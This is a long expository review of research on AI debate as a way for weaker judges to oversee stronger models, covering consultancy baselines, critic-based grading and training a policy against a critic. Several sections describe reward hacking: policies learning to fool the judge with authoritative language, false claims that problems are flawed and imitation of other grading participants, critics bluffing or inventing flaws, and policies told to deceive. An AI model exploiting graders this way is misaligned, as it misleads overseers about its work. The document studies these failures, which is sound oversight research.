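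Arnesen and colleagues tested two further versions of consultancy that help separate the effect of seeing evidence for both answers from the effect of rebuttal. With one consultant, the judge was right 68 percent of the time. Accuracy rose to 72 percent when the researchers ran a separate consultancy for each answer and averaged the judge's confidence, and to 75 percent when the judge saw both consultants' speeches together, although neither consultant had seen the other's argument. Full debate reached 77 percent, so most of the improvement came from seeing the evidence on both sides. Judges were as accurate after one-turn debates, in which neither debater could reply to the other, as after two-turn debates.

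The AI judge did much better when it read the story than when it read a debate about it. The size of this gap for people is unclear, because Khan and colleagues took their estimate of how well human judges do with the story from an earlier study rather than testing it. Kenton and colleagues found that AI judges, even the weakest, also did best on three hidden-article tasks when they could read the article. In these experiments, debate makes up for some of what the judge loses by not reading the text.

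That can still help a judge who has no time to read the source, as with the blood-pressure summary. The experiments are less informative about a judge who has all the material but cannot follow the reasoning, as might happen with a long proof or a complicated program.

### Forced advocacy and the one-sided baseline

Much of the evidence for debate is a comparison with consultancy, so it matters how researchers set consultancy up. Khan and colleagues assigned the consultant the wrong answer in half of the sessions. Suppose the judge sides with a consultant who has the right answer at rate t, and with one who has the wrong answer at rate g. The judge's accuracy is then

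½·t + ½·(1 − g) = ½ + ½·(t − g).

A judge who always agrees with the consultant scores 50 percent. The AI judge's 54 percent in the table means that t and g differ by only 8 points.

In open consultancy, if the model's own answer is right with probability p and the judge accepts its honest mistakes at rate f, accuracy becomes

p·t + (1 − p)·(1 − f).

When the consultant chooses which answer to defend, a judge who always agrees is right as often as the consultant. In the 2024 experiments by Kenton and colleagues, the consultant chose correctly on 88 percent of questions about hidden articles, so this judge would score 88 percent, compared with 50 percent when the consultant is assigned an answer. Part of debate's lead over assigned consultancy therefore comes from how often the researchers made the consultant defend a false answer. Kenton and colleagues call assigned consultancy a weak baseline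 for this reason.

Assigned consultancy is still informative, because it shows what happens when a capable model tries to make a wrong answer convincing. It comes close to measuring g in the reward edge, the rate at which the judge accepts work built to convince. Open consultancy mostly measures f, because the model's wrong answers are mistakes it then defends, and a low f alone would not show that honest work earns more reward. Debate experiments also come close to measuring g when sides are assigned, but mostly measure f when the model picks its own answer.

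### Judges who see everything

Kenton and colleagues tested debate on nine tasks, with 128 questions from each. In three of the tasks, the debaters could read an article that was hidden from the judge. The other six covered mathematics and coding, logic, science, general knowledge, common misconceptions and questions about images, and in these the judge saw everything the debaters saw. The debaters were copies of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the judges were mostly weaker models.

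Debate beat assigned consultancy on all types of task. It also beat the unaided judge on tasks with a hidden article, except with the weakest judge, Gemma 7B. On text questions with nothing hidden, debate made Gemma 7B less accurate than when it answered alone, gave GPT-3.5 a small but statistically significant improvement, and made no significant difference to Gemini 1.0 Pro. It also reduced the accuracy of Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was judging debates between copies of itself. On the image questions, debate made no statistically significant difference.

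Kenton and colleagues regard the two middle judges as the most informative, since Gemma 7B was probably too weak to follow the debates and Gemini 1.5 Pro had no stronger model to learn from. If they are right, debate gave little or no benefit when the judge could see everything. They suggest that models might judge debates better with practice, because their training mostly teaches them to answer questions directly. But the debaters' training had encouraged honesty, which may have made them poor advocates for wrong answers. That would have made the judge's job easier than it would be with debaters trained to win.

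The comparison between open consultancy and open debate is more encouraging. In open debate, one model defends the answer it chooses and its opponent defends the other. Judges in open consultancy tended to accept the consultant's choice whether it was right or wrong. In open debate, they were much better at rejecting wrong choices, though somewhat worse at accepting right ones.

Overall accuracy mostly hides this benefit. On the text questions with nothing hidden, the model's own choice was right 84 percent of the time, so rejecting one more percentage point of the correct answers cancels a gain of about five points on the wrong ones. On the questions with hidden articles, open consultancy produced higher accuracy than open debate, partly because a judge who agrees with a model that is usually right will usually be right too. But a grader who does this rewards the model's mistakes as much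 as its correct answers.

### Five pairs of models on code and logic

Elasky and colleagues designed their study around grading. A proposer solves a problem, and a critic reads the solution and says whether it agrees. Both then write two rounds of speeches, and a weaker judge decides whether the solution is correct. The researchers compared this debate format with open consultancy and two shorter formats. In one, the judge sees only the solution, and in the other it also sees the critic's opening assessment.

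The problems came from two sources with reliable answer keys. The researchers used 976 programming problems from CodeContests+, a version of CodeContests with improved tests, and counted a program as correct if it passed the hidden tests. They also used 120 visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. Each puzzle shows several examples of grids transformed by an unstated rule, and the solver must infer the rule and produce the exact grid for a new case. In both tasks, the judge saw the whole problem but not the hidden tests or target grid.

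Elasky and colleagues score the judge with a measure called macro-F1, because a judge can get high accuracy by approving nearly everything. Let A be the number of correct solutions the judge accepts, D the number of wrong solutions it rejects, W the number of wrong solutions it accepts and R the number of correct solutions it rejects. Then

- F1 for correct solutions = 2A / (2A + W + R)
- F1 for wrong solutions = 2D / (2D + W + R)

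and macro-F1 is the average of the two.

Suppose 80 of 100 solutions are correct. A judge that accepts all of them is 80 percent accurate, but its F1 for wrong solutions is zero and its macro-F1 is 0.44. A second judge accepts 72 of the correct solutions and 8 of the wrong ones. Its accuracy is barely higher, at 84 percent, but its macro-F1 is 0.75.

The table gives the main results. In each pair, the first model served as proposer and critic, and the second as judge. The solve rates show how often each model solved the problems by itself. The last three columns give the percentage of all solutions that were wrong but that the judge accepted.

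| Debater and judge | Task | Solve rates | Macro-F1, debate minus consultancy | Solution only | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 74%, 65% | +14.0 points | 17.0% | 16.0% | 8.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | ARC | 63%, 13% | +14.0 points | 13.3% | 18.3% | 8.3% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | ARC | 61%, 29% | +15.7 points | 16.0% | 27.7% | 18.5% |
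| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 68%, 59% | +1.4 points | 13.0% | 13.5% | 13.5% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 65%, 52% | −0.2 points | 11.3% | 13.3% | 14.9% |

Debate helped in the first three pairs and made no detectable difference in the other two. The study was large enough to rule out gains of more than about 3 to 5 points in those two, though smaller gains are possible. The gain in the larger Qwen pair fell to 7.3 points when the researchers gave the judge simpler instructions, and they consider this the more reliable estimate. The gains in the three successful pairs therefore range from about 7 to 16 points.

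In those pairs, switching from consultancy to debate cut false positives by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points, measured as a share of all solutions, and the judges rejected hardly any more correct solutions. The drop is larger as a share of wrong solutions. In the larger Qwen pair, the judge accepted about 61 percent of wrong solutions after consultancy and about 33 percent after debate.

The Opus judge's results show why the choice of baseline matters. The judge accepted slightly more wrong solutions after a debate than when it saw the solution alone. But when it saw the solution alone, it also rejected about a third of the correct ones, apparently because it could not solve the puzzles well enough to recognise a right answer. Adding the proposer's defence fixed that problem but made the judge too willing to accept wrong solutions. Debate kept nearly all of the improvement on correct solutions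 and removed much of the increase in wrong ones accepted.

The main limitation for the reward edge is that every wrong solution in this study was a failed honest attempt, not work built to convince, so the study measured f but not g. An honest attempt's average reward is the share of solutions that the judge accepts. In the larger Qwen pair, this share fell from about 86 percent after consultancy to 79 percent after debate, because the judge accepted fewer honest failures. Debate would reduce the reward edge there only if it also lowered the acceptance of work built to convince by more than 7 points. It would easily do so if the critic exposed such work as well as it exposed honest mistakes, but training would push a policy toward work that the critic is worse at exposing.

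### When the critic helps the judge

Elasky and colleagues explain the split between the five pairs with two conditions. The critic has to be better than the judge at telling correct solutions from wrong ones, and the judge has to check the criticism instead of just repeating it.

They test the first condition by comparing the critic's own verdicts with those of a judge who sees only the solution. A critic that is no more accurate than the judge can do little to improve the judge's verdicts. In the larger Qwen pair, macro-F1 works out at about 0.86 for the critic and 0.66 for the judge. In the gpt-oss pair, it is about 0.73 for the critic and 0.79 for the judge, and in the smaller Qwen pair the two are practically equal.

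The critic needs an advantage over the judge; being better at checking solutions than at writing them is not enough. In all five pairs, models solved 60 to 74 percent of problems but judged 76 to 91 percent of solutions correctly. The judge benefits from this difference too, which qualifies the hope that critique will work because judging is easier than answering.

To test the second condition, the researchers had Claude Opus read the judges' reasoning and record whether each correct verdict rested on the judge's own checking. In the three successful pairs, the judges checked 88 to 100 percent of the time in both consultancy and debate. The rate fell from 82 percent in consultancy to 31 percent in debate in the gpt-oss pair, and from 67 to 53 percent in the smaller Qwen pair. Nobody compared Claude Opus's labels with a person's, so the exact rates are uncertain, but the fall in the gpt-oss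 pair is too large to be explained by small labelling errors.

In one programming problem, for example, the program had to build a tree, a branching structure of connected points, in which the sizes of all the subtrees added up to a requested total. The proposer's program refused a request only if the total was too large or smaller than n, the number of points. But the smallest total any tree can have is 2n − 1. When the judge saw only the program, it checked the examples in the problem statement and an easy case, then accepted the program. In the debate, the critic pointed out the true minimum. The judge recalculated it for three points, got 5, and found that the program would accept an impossible request for a smaller total.

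In a problem from the gpt-oss pair, the critic also found a real bug: the program gave the wrong output for an input of zero, when it should have given 1. The judge made a table of test cases and wrote that the program had a special rule for zero, although it had none. The judge then declared the critic mistaken with 99 percent confidence, so the correct critique did not change the grade.

The critics also made mistakes, usually by approving wrong solutions, which they did for 7 to 20 percent of all solutions. They rarely objected to correct solutions on the ARC puzzles, but did so for 3.0 to 10.7 percent of all solutions on the programming problems. Elasky and colleagues suggest that a false account of what a program does sounds plausible to a judge who cannot run it, whereas a judge can quickly spot a false rule in an ARC puzzle by checking it against the examples. In other kinds of work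 too, critics might invent flaws more successfully where the judge cannot check them quickly.

In 89 to 100 percent of the judges' false positives on ARC, depending on the pair and format, the judge had adopted the proposer's rule and tested the answer against that rule instead of against the puzzle. A coherent but wrong explanation wins approval this way because every step agrees with the proposer's premise. A useful critic offers a different rule or points to an example that the proposer's rule does not fit.

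The evidence for the two conditions is limited, and it comes from only five pairs. Both conditions held in three pairs and both failed in the other two, so the study cannot show which condition matters more. The successful pairs were also the most capable, and ARC was much harder for the judges than the programming problems. Elasky and colleagues describe the explanation as a hypothesis.

These results may not establish the need for checking. In the successful pairs, judges who saw the critic's assessment ended up within 3 points of the critic's own macro-F1, so a judge who simply copied the critic would have done about as well. The experiment did not train the critic with rewards for persuading the judge. Under such training, copying would become dangerous because the judge would have no defence against invented flaws.

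A further test supports the first condition. The researchers kept the larger Qwen pair's debates but replaced the judge with the 122B model, which had also written the solutions and criticism. The judge's macro-F1 when grading from the solutions alone rose from 0.66 to 0.80, while its score after debate stayed at about 0.84. Debate's lead over consultancy shrank from 14.0 to 3.3 points. With the simpler instructions as well, the lead was 1.9 points and no longer statistically significant. For this pair, debate improved grading roughly as much as a better judge did, so it is useful mainly when no better judge is available.

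The simpler instructions helped the original judge because the first version had sometimes led it to invent a failure even when the proposer and critic both correctly said that a program worked. That version had told the judge to distrust the proposer, build its own test and name a concrete failure before rejecting a program. In one case, the judge claimed that a line corrupted the last item in a list, although the line just before it prevented this. The simplification made the gpt-oss judge worse in every format, however, so developers would have to test a judge's instructions on the model that will use them.

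Results of this kind also depend on a sound answer key. In an earlier experiment by Elasky and Nakasako on BigCodeBench, another set of programming tasks, debate appeared to raise the judge's false-positive rate from 30 percent, when the judge saw only the solution, to 90 percent. They traced this to ambiguous instructions and faulty tests. One task described a range of dates that included both endpoints, but its tests accepted only a series one day too short. Both debaters wrote programs that followed the description, and the judge approved them, but the programs failed the tests. An automated review later flagged problems in 57 percent of the tasks. The explanation is plausible, but it means the favourable results come from tasks the researchers selected for their reliable keys.

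### One critique compared with a full debate

Nearly all the benefit in the three successful pairs came from the critic's opening assessment. In 94 to 99 percent of cases, judges who read only the solution and this assessment gave the same verdict as judges who read the full debate. The single critique cost roughly a quarter to a half as much to run as the full debate. On the programming problems, adding a second consultant instead of a critic made no significant difference with the larger Qwen pair and made the judge worse with the smaller one.

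Kenton and colleagues also found no significant difference between one and three turns, and the single-turn debates in Arnesen and colleagues' study were as accurate as the longer ones. The researchers who first proposed debate expected rebuttal to be one of its main strengths, since an opponent could expose a flaw that the judge would have missed. In these experiments, judges benefited mostly from a second opinion, and the replies to it added little. Rebuttals could matter more when training rewards the debaters for winning, which Kenton, Janzer and colleagues tested in 2026.

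The protocol used by Elasky and colleagues may also not count as debate. In *When does debate help a weak judge*, a discussion of the study on the forum LessWrong, one commenter objected that the protocol "just sounds like a scaffolded grader", meaning an ordinary grader with some extra steps. They argued that oversight research should test models that are actually trying to defeat each other. The researchers agreed that their format was not adversarial and said they wanted to test competitive versions with training, though this might be expensive.

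Given this objection, the low rate of invented flaws may not fully carry over to critics trained for reward. The instructions told the critic to agree with any reasonable solution and said that both sides could win. A critic rewarded only when the judge rejects the solution has no reason to agree, and might invent many more flaws. The judges in the successful pairs followed their critics closely, so honest work could lose much of its reward.

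### Larger gaps in capability

Even if debate works best when the critic knows more than the judge, a larger difference is not always better, because the judge still has to understand the debate. Gemma 7B gained nothing from the debates that helped stronger judges, even when the debaters had an article that it could not see. Qwen3-4B, the smallest judge in Elasky and colleagues' study, also gained nothing, although the critic in that study had no advantage over the judge.

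Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied how the success of oversight changes as the capability gap between the two sides grows. They rated models by general capability and had them play four games in which one side oversees the other: debate, the social deduction game Mafia, a search for backdoors in code and a wargame. In the debate game, two models argued over questions from TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, and a third model judged. The judge became more accurate as its capability rose, while the debaters' success stayed about the same as their capability rose, as one would expect when they compete against each other.

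According to Elasky and colleagues' summary, at a fixed difference in Elo rating, debate had the highest success rate of the four games, but success fell in every game as the overseen model became stronger. Their own study found larger gains in more capable pairs. The two findings are compatible because the studies measure different things. A critic can greatly improve a judge's verdicts while the judge still makes more mistakes than it would with a weaker opponent. The falling success rate is more worrying for a developer whose policy keeps improving while the judge stays the same, because the grades after debate determine the reward.

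The form of the debate may also matter. Khan and colleagues strictly limited rounds and words, whereas Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues (2026) studied freer-form debates in *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy*. The simple debates in Engels and colleagues' study also relied on both models faithfully arguing against each other. Michael and colleagues note that on some questions the best strategy for both debaters may be to make arguments too complex for the judge to follow, so that the debate ends in a stalemate.

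## Training a model against a critic

A critic that helps a judge grade a fixed set of answers may still fail during training, when a policy has thousands of attempts to find errors that both the critic and the judge miss. In a study published in August 2026, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this by training a policy with and without a critic and tracking how many problems it solved as training went on. Arnesen and colleagues had trained debaters to defend assigned answers. In the DeepMind study the policy chose its own answers, so the researchers could see whether the rewards were making them better or worse.

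### How the training worked

The policy was a language model in the class of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. It trained on competition mathematics problems whose final answers a program could check against an answer key. The judge was a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which the researchers kept fixed during training. On its own, the judge solved about 66 percent of the problems. The policy started slightly below that level and soon passed it. The researchers wanted the policy to become stronger than the judge because they expect developers to grade each new generation of models with the previous one.

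A debate went as follows:

1. The policy reads a problem, reasons privately and writes a solution that ends in a final answer.
2. The critic reads the problem and the solution, reasons privately and writes a short critique.
3. The judge reads the problem, the solution and the critique, and decides whether the final answer is right. It does this eight times independently.
4. The solution earns r, the share of the eight verdicts in its favour, and the critique earns 1 − r.

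If six of the eight verdicts favour the solution, it earns 0.75 and the critique earns 0.25. One model wrote both the solutions and the critiques, under different instructions, and each role took up about half of every training round. To train the critic, for example, the system generated several critiques of one solution and compared the rewards they earned.

In the baseline, the judge graded the solution without a critique. The researchers also ran RLVR, in which the answer key supplied the reward, to see roughly how well the policy could do with perfect grades. In the other main runs, they used the answer key only for measurement. They trained on half the problems and reported accuracy on the other half.

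### A measure of the judge's errors

To find out whether the policy was exploiting the judge, the researchers tracked the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which runs from −1 to 1. A judge scores 1 if every verdict matches the answer key, and 0 if the verdicts have no relation to it. As in the macro-F1 formulas, A and R count the correct solutions that the judge accepts and rejects, and W and D count the wrong ones that it accepts and rejects. Then

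MCC = (A·D − W·R) / √[(A + W)(A + R)(D + W)(D + R)].

The table applies this to 100 solutions, of which 70 are correct. The numbers are invented.

| Judge (invented) | Correct solutions accepted | Wrong solutions accepted | Average reward | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 63 of 70 | 9 of 30 | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| Misled by the policy | 68 of 70 | 24 of 30 | 0.92 | 0.29 |
| Misled by the critic | 21 of 70 | 1 of 30 | 0.22 | 0.29 |

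In the second row, the policy earns much more than before without solving any more problems. In the third, the critic has persuaded the judge to reject most of the correct solutions. Kenton and colleagues define reward hacking as a fall in MCC during training, which covers both cases, but the two affect the policy differently. When the policy misleads the judge, a correct solution earns 0.97 on average and a wrong one 0.80, so being correct adds only 0.17 to the reward. When the critic misleads the judge, a correct solution earns only 0.30, but a wrong one earns 0.03, so being correct adds 0.27.

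The formula is easier to connect with the reward edge in another form. Suppose a share a of the solutions is correct, and the judge accepts correct work at rate t, wrong work at rate w and a share q of all work. Then

MCC = (t − w) · √[a(1 − a) / (q(1 − q))].

Here w covers all of the policy's wrong work, including both ordinary mistakes and work that has become convincing to the judge. If w rises during training while the judge stays the same, the policy's wrong answers are becoming more convincing.

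### Accuracy with and without a critic

At their best, the policies solved the following shares of the held-out problems.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy | Training runs |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.63% | 3 |
| Judge with a critic | 74.74% | 4 |
| Answer key (RLVR) | 77.30% | 1 |

Kenton and colleagues summarise this by saying that debate recovered 45 percent of the performance gap. The gap is the difference between training on the judge's verdicts and training on the answer key, so the calculation is

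(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 ≈ 0.45.

The percentage is less certain than it looks because the RLVR figure comes from only one run. If RLVR's true peak were 75.85 percent, the researchers' lower bound, the same calculation would give about 66 percent. The researchers estimate a 99.87 percent probability that debate has the higher peak, but they accept that this is overconfident because it treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

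The two-point gain is modest and matters less than what happened after accuracy peaked. Without a critic, the policy's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell and the judge's MCC steadily declined. Training was reinforcing changes that made solutions more convincing but less often right, as expected with a positive reward edge. With a critic, the reward rose less, the MCC held up for much longer and accuracy stayed near its peak.

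Comparing peaks also makes the baseline look better than it would in practice, because the researchers used the answer key to find the best point in each run. A developer without a key would see only a rising reward and would probably train past that point.

For example, the judge accepted a wrong answer to this problem. Over a day, a boss puts nine numbered letters on a secretary's pile one at a time, and the secretary types the top letter whenever there is time. By lunch the secretary has typed letter 8, and the question is how many typing orders are possible for the afternoon. The baseline policy assumed that letter 9 had not yet arrived and that the secretary would type it before any older letters, which gave 2⁷ = 128 orders. But the secretary may have typed letter 9 before lunch, or may type it after some of the older ones, and counting those cases gives 704. The policy stated its assumption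 very confidently, and the judge repeated the argument.

The baseline policy also learned cruder tricks. It used authoritative language, claimed that problems were flawed and added text that imitated another participant in the grading. By 30 percent of the way through training, about 90 percent of its solutions contained such imitation, and by 60 percent of the way, almost all did. Over the run, the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

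The policy trained with a critic did not show the same behaviour, although it still took shortcuts and occasionally called a problem flawed. In one debate, the policy found a lower bound on a quantity and treated it as the smallest possible value. The critic objected that no positive real numbers reach that bound. The judge confirmed this with its own calculation and rejected the answer.

Debate reached its peak more slowly. To keep training stable, the researchers had cut the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, to a quarter of the baseline's, and only half of the training went into solutions. A steady win rate could mean that both roles had stopped learning or that both were improving equally fast. To tell which, the researchers paired the policy from one point in training with critics from slightly earlier and later points. The policy seemed to improve until about 40 percent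 of the way through training, and the critic until about 25 percent.

### Why the exploits spread

With RLVR, the policy earned much more reward on its training problems than on held-out ones, but this gap was small with an AI judge. When the researchers repeated the comparison with a fifth of the training data, the gap grew a lot with RLVR and only a little with the judge.

A small difference means that what the model learned also works on new problems, and part of what the baseline policy learned was how to convince the judge. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a weakness in the judge may be the same on every question, while mathematical skill is more specific to the question. If so, a policy could learn an exploit from a few badly graded tasks and use it on many others, even if the developer graded most tasks well.

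Two simpler changes to the grading made the results worse. In one, the judge picked the better of two solutions. It often chose for reasons other than correctness, so the policy learned to exploit it faster than in the baseline. In the other, the policy had to write its solution in short numbered steps that the judge could check one at a time. Accuracy peaked lower and then fell faster than in the baseline. The researchers suspect that the format took effort away from the mathematics.

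### A weaker judge and a rebuttal

The normal judge could solve many of the problems without the critic. To make it rely more on the debate, the researchers turned off its private reasoning and limited its answers to fewer than fifty words. They then compared training with no critic, with a critique, and with a critique followed by the policy's rebuttal.

Each extra turn made the weakened judge's MCC more stable and the trained policy more accurate. With a rebuttal, the weakened judge trained a policy nearly as accurate as the one the normal judge trained with a critique alone. The weakened judge's MCC started lower than the normal judge's but declined at a similar rate. Kenton and colleagues infer that the rate of decline may matter more than the starting level. Random errors mainly slow learning, but if a judge keeps getting worse, the policy or critic is probably learning to exploit it.

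The debates were poor. The critic mostly bluffed when facing the weakened judge, for example by misquoting the solution or falsely claiming that the policy had misread the problem. When the policy could reply, it also used emphatic and accusatory language. But the judge focused more on the mathematics when the policy replied, perhaps because the reply made a bluff easier to spot.

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small policies without critics and found that they fooled better judges to a lesser degree. A wider capability gap between policy and judge did not appear to make hacking faster, but twelve pairings were too few to be sure.

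### Policies with instructions to deceive

Kenton and colleagues also tried starting with a policy meant to mislead. They told it to solve each problem privately and then write a convincing solution with a subtle mistake and a wrong final answer. The reward stayed the same.

Accuracy began much lower than with normal instructions, but training raised it to a similar peak. By late in training, the policy was ignoring the instruction to give wrong answers and solving the problems. Correct solutions therefore earned more reward than deliberate deception in this set-up, possibly because the policy was bad at deceiving. At first its solutions contained unexplained leaps, and it sometimes wrote openly that it was supposed to give a wrong answer.

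The policy also abandoned the instruction to deceive when there was no critic, so debate did not cause that change. Debate did again keep the judge more reliable afterwards. With the weakened judge and no critic, the policy spent about the first fifth of training learning to disregard the instruction, then learned to exploit the judge even though it had given up deliberate deception.

With the weakened judge, the researchers also told the critic to push for the wrong verdict by defending wrong solutions and attacking correct ones. The policy reached about the same peak accuracy, but the judge did worse. Training did not stop the critic from inventing errors, which is unsurprising because the critic gains reward when it gets a correct solution rejected. The reward discourages only the other half of the instruction, since the critic loses reward when it defends a wrong solution.

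The researchers call this a mild test and leave tests of deception learned in training for later work. An instruction in the prompt is probably easier to override than behavior learned from earlier rewards.

### When the critic misleads the judge

The good results depended on limiting the length of critiques. In preliminary runs without a limit, the critiques grew much longer and the critic won on almost every problem, because the judge tended to favour longer arguments. Policy accuracy collapsed, as Kenton and colleagues explain in a post about the experiment.

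If the critic wins nearly every debate, right and wrong solutions earn almost the same reward. Training then does little to favor right solutions, and any remaining differences in reward may depend on something other than correctness.

The researchers tried limiting critiques to 50, 100 and 150 words, and deducted more reward the further a critique went over the limit. The critic could still reason privately at any length. Training went similarly at all three limits, although at 150 words the critic became more aggressive and sometimes dominated. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training with current models probably leads the players to hack the judge unless some rule restrains them.

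Asking the critic to be honest did not restrain it. Training produced the same behaviour whether the instructions told it to confirm correct solutions and raise only errors that changed the answer, or asked for the strongest evidence against the solution. The critic often conceded early in training but rarely did later. It pointed out real gaps in the reasoning, but also quibbled about the wording of problems, such as whether a number had to be real. The critic occasionally won a few of the eight verdicts with these quibbles, but rarely a majority.

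Kenton and colleagues argue that a dishonest critic is mostly acceptable. A developer would deploy only the policy's first response and discard the rest of the debate, so the critic's job is to make the strongest case it can, much as a lawyer does regardless of guilt. Going second also gives the critic an advantage, since it can fit its attack to the solution, while the policy has to write a solution that survives any attack. The researchers see some value in this because it sets a high standard for solutions.

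However, a critic that can win by bluffing has less incentive to look for real flaws. The researchers also acknowledge that the word limit rules out long explanations as well as long bluffs. The objection to the unreachable lower bound took fewer than a hundred words, but a mistake that depends on several distant parts of a long argument might take many more to explain.

A developer could restrain the critic by checking its objections instead of shortening them. In *RLAC* (2025), the critic names a requirement that the output probably fails to meet, and an external validator checks whether it does. Both the critic and the generator are trained on the result, so an invented objection should not benefit the critic. The method therefore depends on a validator that can check each objection reliably. It works better for an objection that one item is missing than for an objection that a whole argument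 is misleading.

### A critic that knows the answer

The critic stopped improving early in the main experiment, so Kenton and colleagues tested whether it could do better. They kept the model that wrote the solutions fixed and trained only the critic, this time using the answer key. In one version, the critic earned reward for correctly saying whether a solution was right, and it learned to do this reasonably well. In the other, it earned reward when the judge reached the correct verdict, and it improved slowly.

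The two rewards measure different things, so the results are not directly comparable. Still, they suggest that the critic could recognise many errors but had difficulty convincing the judge of them. The judge's verdicts may have been too noisy to learn from, or the critiques may rarely have changed them. Saunders and colleagues found a related problem in summaries, where models seemed to detect flaws that their critiques left out. Here, rewarding the critic for convincing the judge gave it a strong incentive to describe the flaws, but it still learned slowly.

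The judge's task may partly explain this. The judge had to rule on the final answer, not the reasoning, and a solution with a faulty step can still reach the right answer. So when the critic exposed such a step, the judge might have had to solve the problem itself before giving a verdict. In tasks where the reasoning also counts, finding one serious flaw could be enough to reject a solution.

### A better policy with a worse judge

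Debate can improve a policy even when the critic misleads the judge. Kenton and colleagues compare their experiment with a similar one by Wells and colleagues (2026), who also trained debaters on mathematics problems with a weaker judge. The policy's accuracy increased, although the critic learned to make spurious objections that got correct solutions rejected.

The third row of the invented MCC table shows how this can happen, where a correct solution still gets a higher reward than a wrong one. Reinforcement learning mainly compares attempts with one another, so low rewards for all of them are not necessarily harmful.

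The reward edge, though, also depends on how often the judge accepts work built to convince. Suppose honest attempts succeed half the time, and the judge at first accepts 90 percent of correct work, 30 percent of honest failures and 50 percent of work built to convince. An honest attempt earns 0.60 on average, so the edge is −0.10. The critic then learns to attack everything, and the three rates fall to 40, 5 and 30 percent. Correct work still earns far more than an honest failure, but an honest attempt now earns only 0.225 on average, so the edge is +0.075. Work built to convince now succeeds less often, but the critic has made it more rewarding than an honest attempt.

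Accuracy rose in the experiment by Wells and colleagues, which suggests that their policy did not find a way to win without solving the problems honestly, at least during training. It is unclear how reassuring this is. According to Kenton and colleagues, the policy could already solve most of the problems, which were easier than those in the DeepMind experiment, and the researchers had limited its reasoning to 768 tokens. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from learning to work within that limit. A policy that rarely succeeds honestly would gain more reward from finding another way to win.

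A developer who has no answer key will also have trouble telling whether the judge has degraded. If the acceptance rate falls, the critic may be finding more real errors or inventing more, and the developer cannot tell which from the reward alone. Grading a small sample by hand would help, but only if the graders can recognise correct work.

### Choosing among many attempts as a stand-in for training

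Reinforcement learning takes a lot of compute, so researchers sometimes imitate it by generating many outputs and selecting the highest-scoring ones. *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* (Gould, Martin and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research group Arcadia Alignment, uses this method to separate the effect of having a critic from the effect of making the critic more persuasive.

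For each problem, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique, at a cost of about $500 per problem. A weaker judge then gave the probability that each solution was right after reading the debate. Best-of-n selection draws n solutions from the pool and keeps the one with the highest score. If a solution ranks k-th from the bottom among N, its chance of selection is

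(k/N)ⁿ − ((k − 1)/N)ⁿ.

The first term is the chance that none of the n draws ranks higher than this solution, and the second subtracts the chance that they all rank lower. With 50 solutions, increasing n from 1 to 10 raises the top solution's chance of being selected from 2 percent to about 18 percent. A larger n puts more pressure on the judge, as more training would. The researchers applied the same pressure to the critic by favouring the critiques that most reduced a solution's score.

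The experiments covered 28 problems drawn from programming tasks, the ARC grid puzzles and mathematical proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. On the programming tasks, selecting solutions without a critic raised the judge's approval but lowered accuracy. With a critic, approval fell and accuracy rose. The critic also reduced judge hacking on the proofs. On the puzzles, selection raised accuracy by about 20 points even without a critic.

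Selecting the most damaging critiques instead of using ordinary ones did not measurably change accuracy on any of the three sources. It did help on five of the ten programming tasks, because the strongest critiques included a specific input on which the program failed. On another task, even the strongest critique included no such input, and optimising the critic reduced accuracy.

One of the study's examples also shows that a persuasive critique can be wrong in its details. The program was meant to calculate the average number of steps a random walk on a branching network takes to visit every point. The critique used a test case of three points in a row, with the walk starting in the middle. According to the critique, the right answer was 4 steps and the program gave 6. The program was wrong, but the right answer is 5, because the walk takes one step to reach one end and an average of four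 more to reach the other. The judge's estimate of the probability that the program was right fell from 59 percent with a vaguer critique to about zero with this one. The judge's verdict was correct, but an equally confident mistake might also have persuaded it to reject a correct program.

In a follow-up, one of the researchers compared two ways to use extra critiques. Averaging the judge's scores over many ordinary critiques of a solution had a large effect. Using the same number of critiques to find the most damaging one added little, except on the programming tasks with rebuttals. A critic may therefore help mostly by letting the judge score the same work several times, which evens out random mistakes, and less by finding the work's weakest point. Averaging does not remove an error that every critique leaves in place, and a policy could still exploit such an error.

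### Does the critic have to learn too?

Kenton and colleagues conclude that training the critic alongside the policy is essential. In preliminary runs, debate with a fixed critic was no better than having no critic, and was sometimes worse. Arcadia Alignment got most of the benefit from an ordinary instruction-following critic.

The two findings may both be right, because selection only partly imitates training. It chooses among outputs the model already produces and treats each problem separately. In reinforcement learning, a policy can learn a trick on one problem, use it on the next and refine it over thousands of attempts. If the critic never changes, the policy can also learn which errors the critic misses, and the judge and critic together become another fixed target. This difference matters because DeepMind found that exploits carry over easily to new problems. Arcadia Alignment's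 researchers say that their results don't settle the question, and that the benefits of a stronger critic might appear only once the policy has begun to exploit the ordinary one.

The DeepMind evidence on this point is also thin. The researchers mention the runs with a fixed critic in one sentence and give no figures, and an outside critic may differ from the policy in ability as well as in whether it learns. Their own critic appeared to stop improving a quarter of the way through training, yet accuracy held up long afterwards. The critic may have learned enough by then, or kept adapting to the policy in ways that comparisons between nearby points in training did not show.

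The evidence on rebuttals is also mixed. They helped DeepMind's weakened judge but gave its normal judge no advantage in preliminary tests, and Elasky and colleagues had found that later turns added little without training. In Arcadia Alignment's study, rebuttals raised accuracy on the programming tasks and puzzles but lowered it on the Lean proofs, where the judge's approval also rose. The replies there seem to have persuaded the judge to dismiss some valid objections. A rebuttal lets the policy expose an invented flaw, but it also gives the policy a second chance to defend a wrong answer. Which matters more probably depends on what the judge can check.

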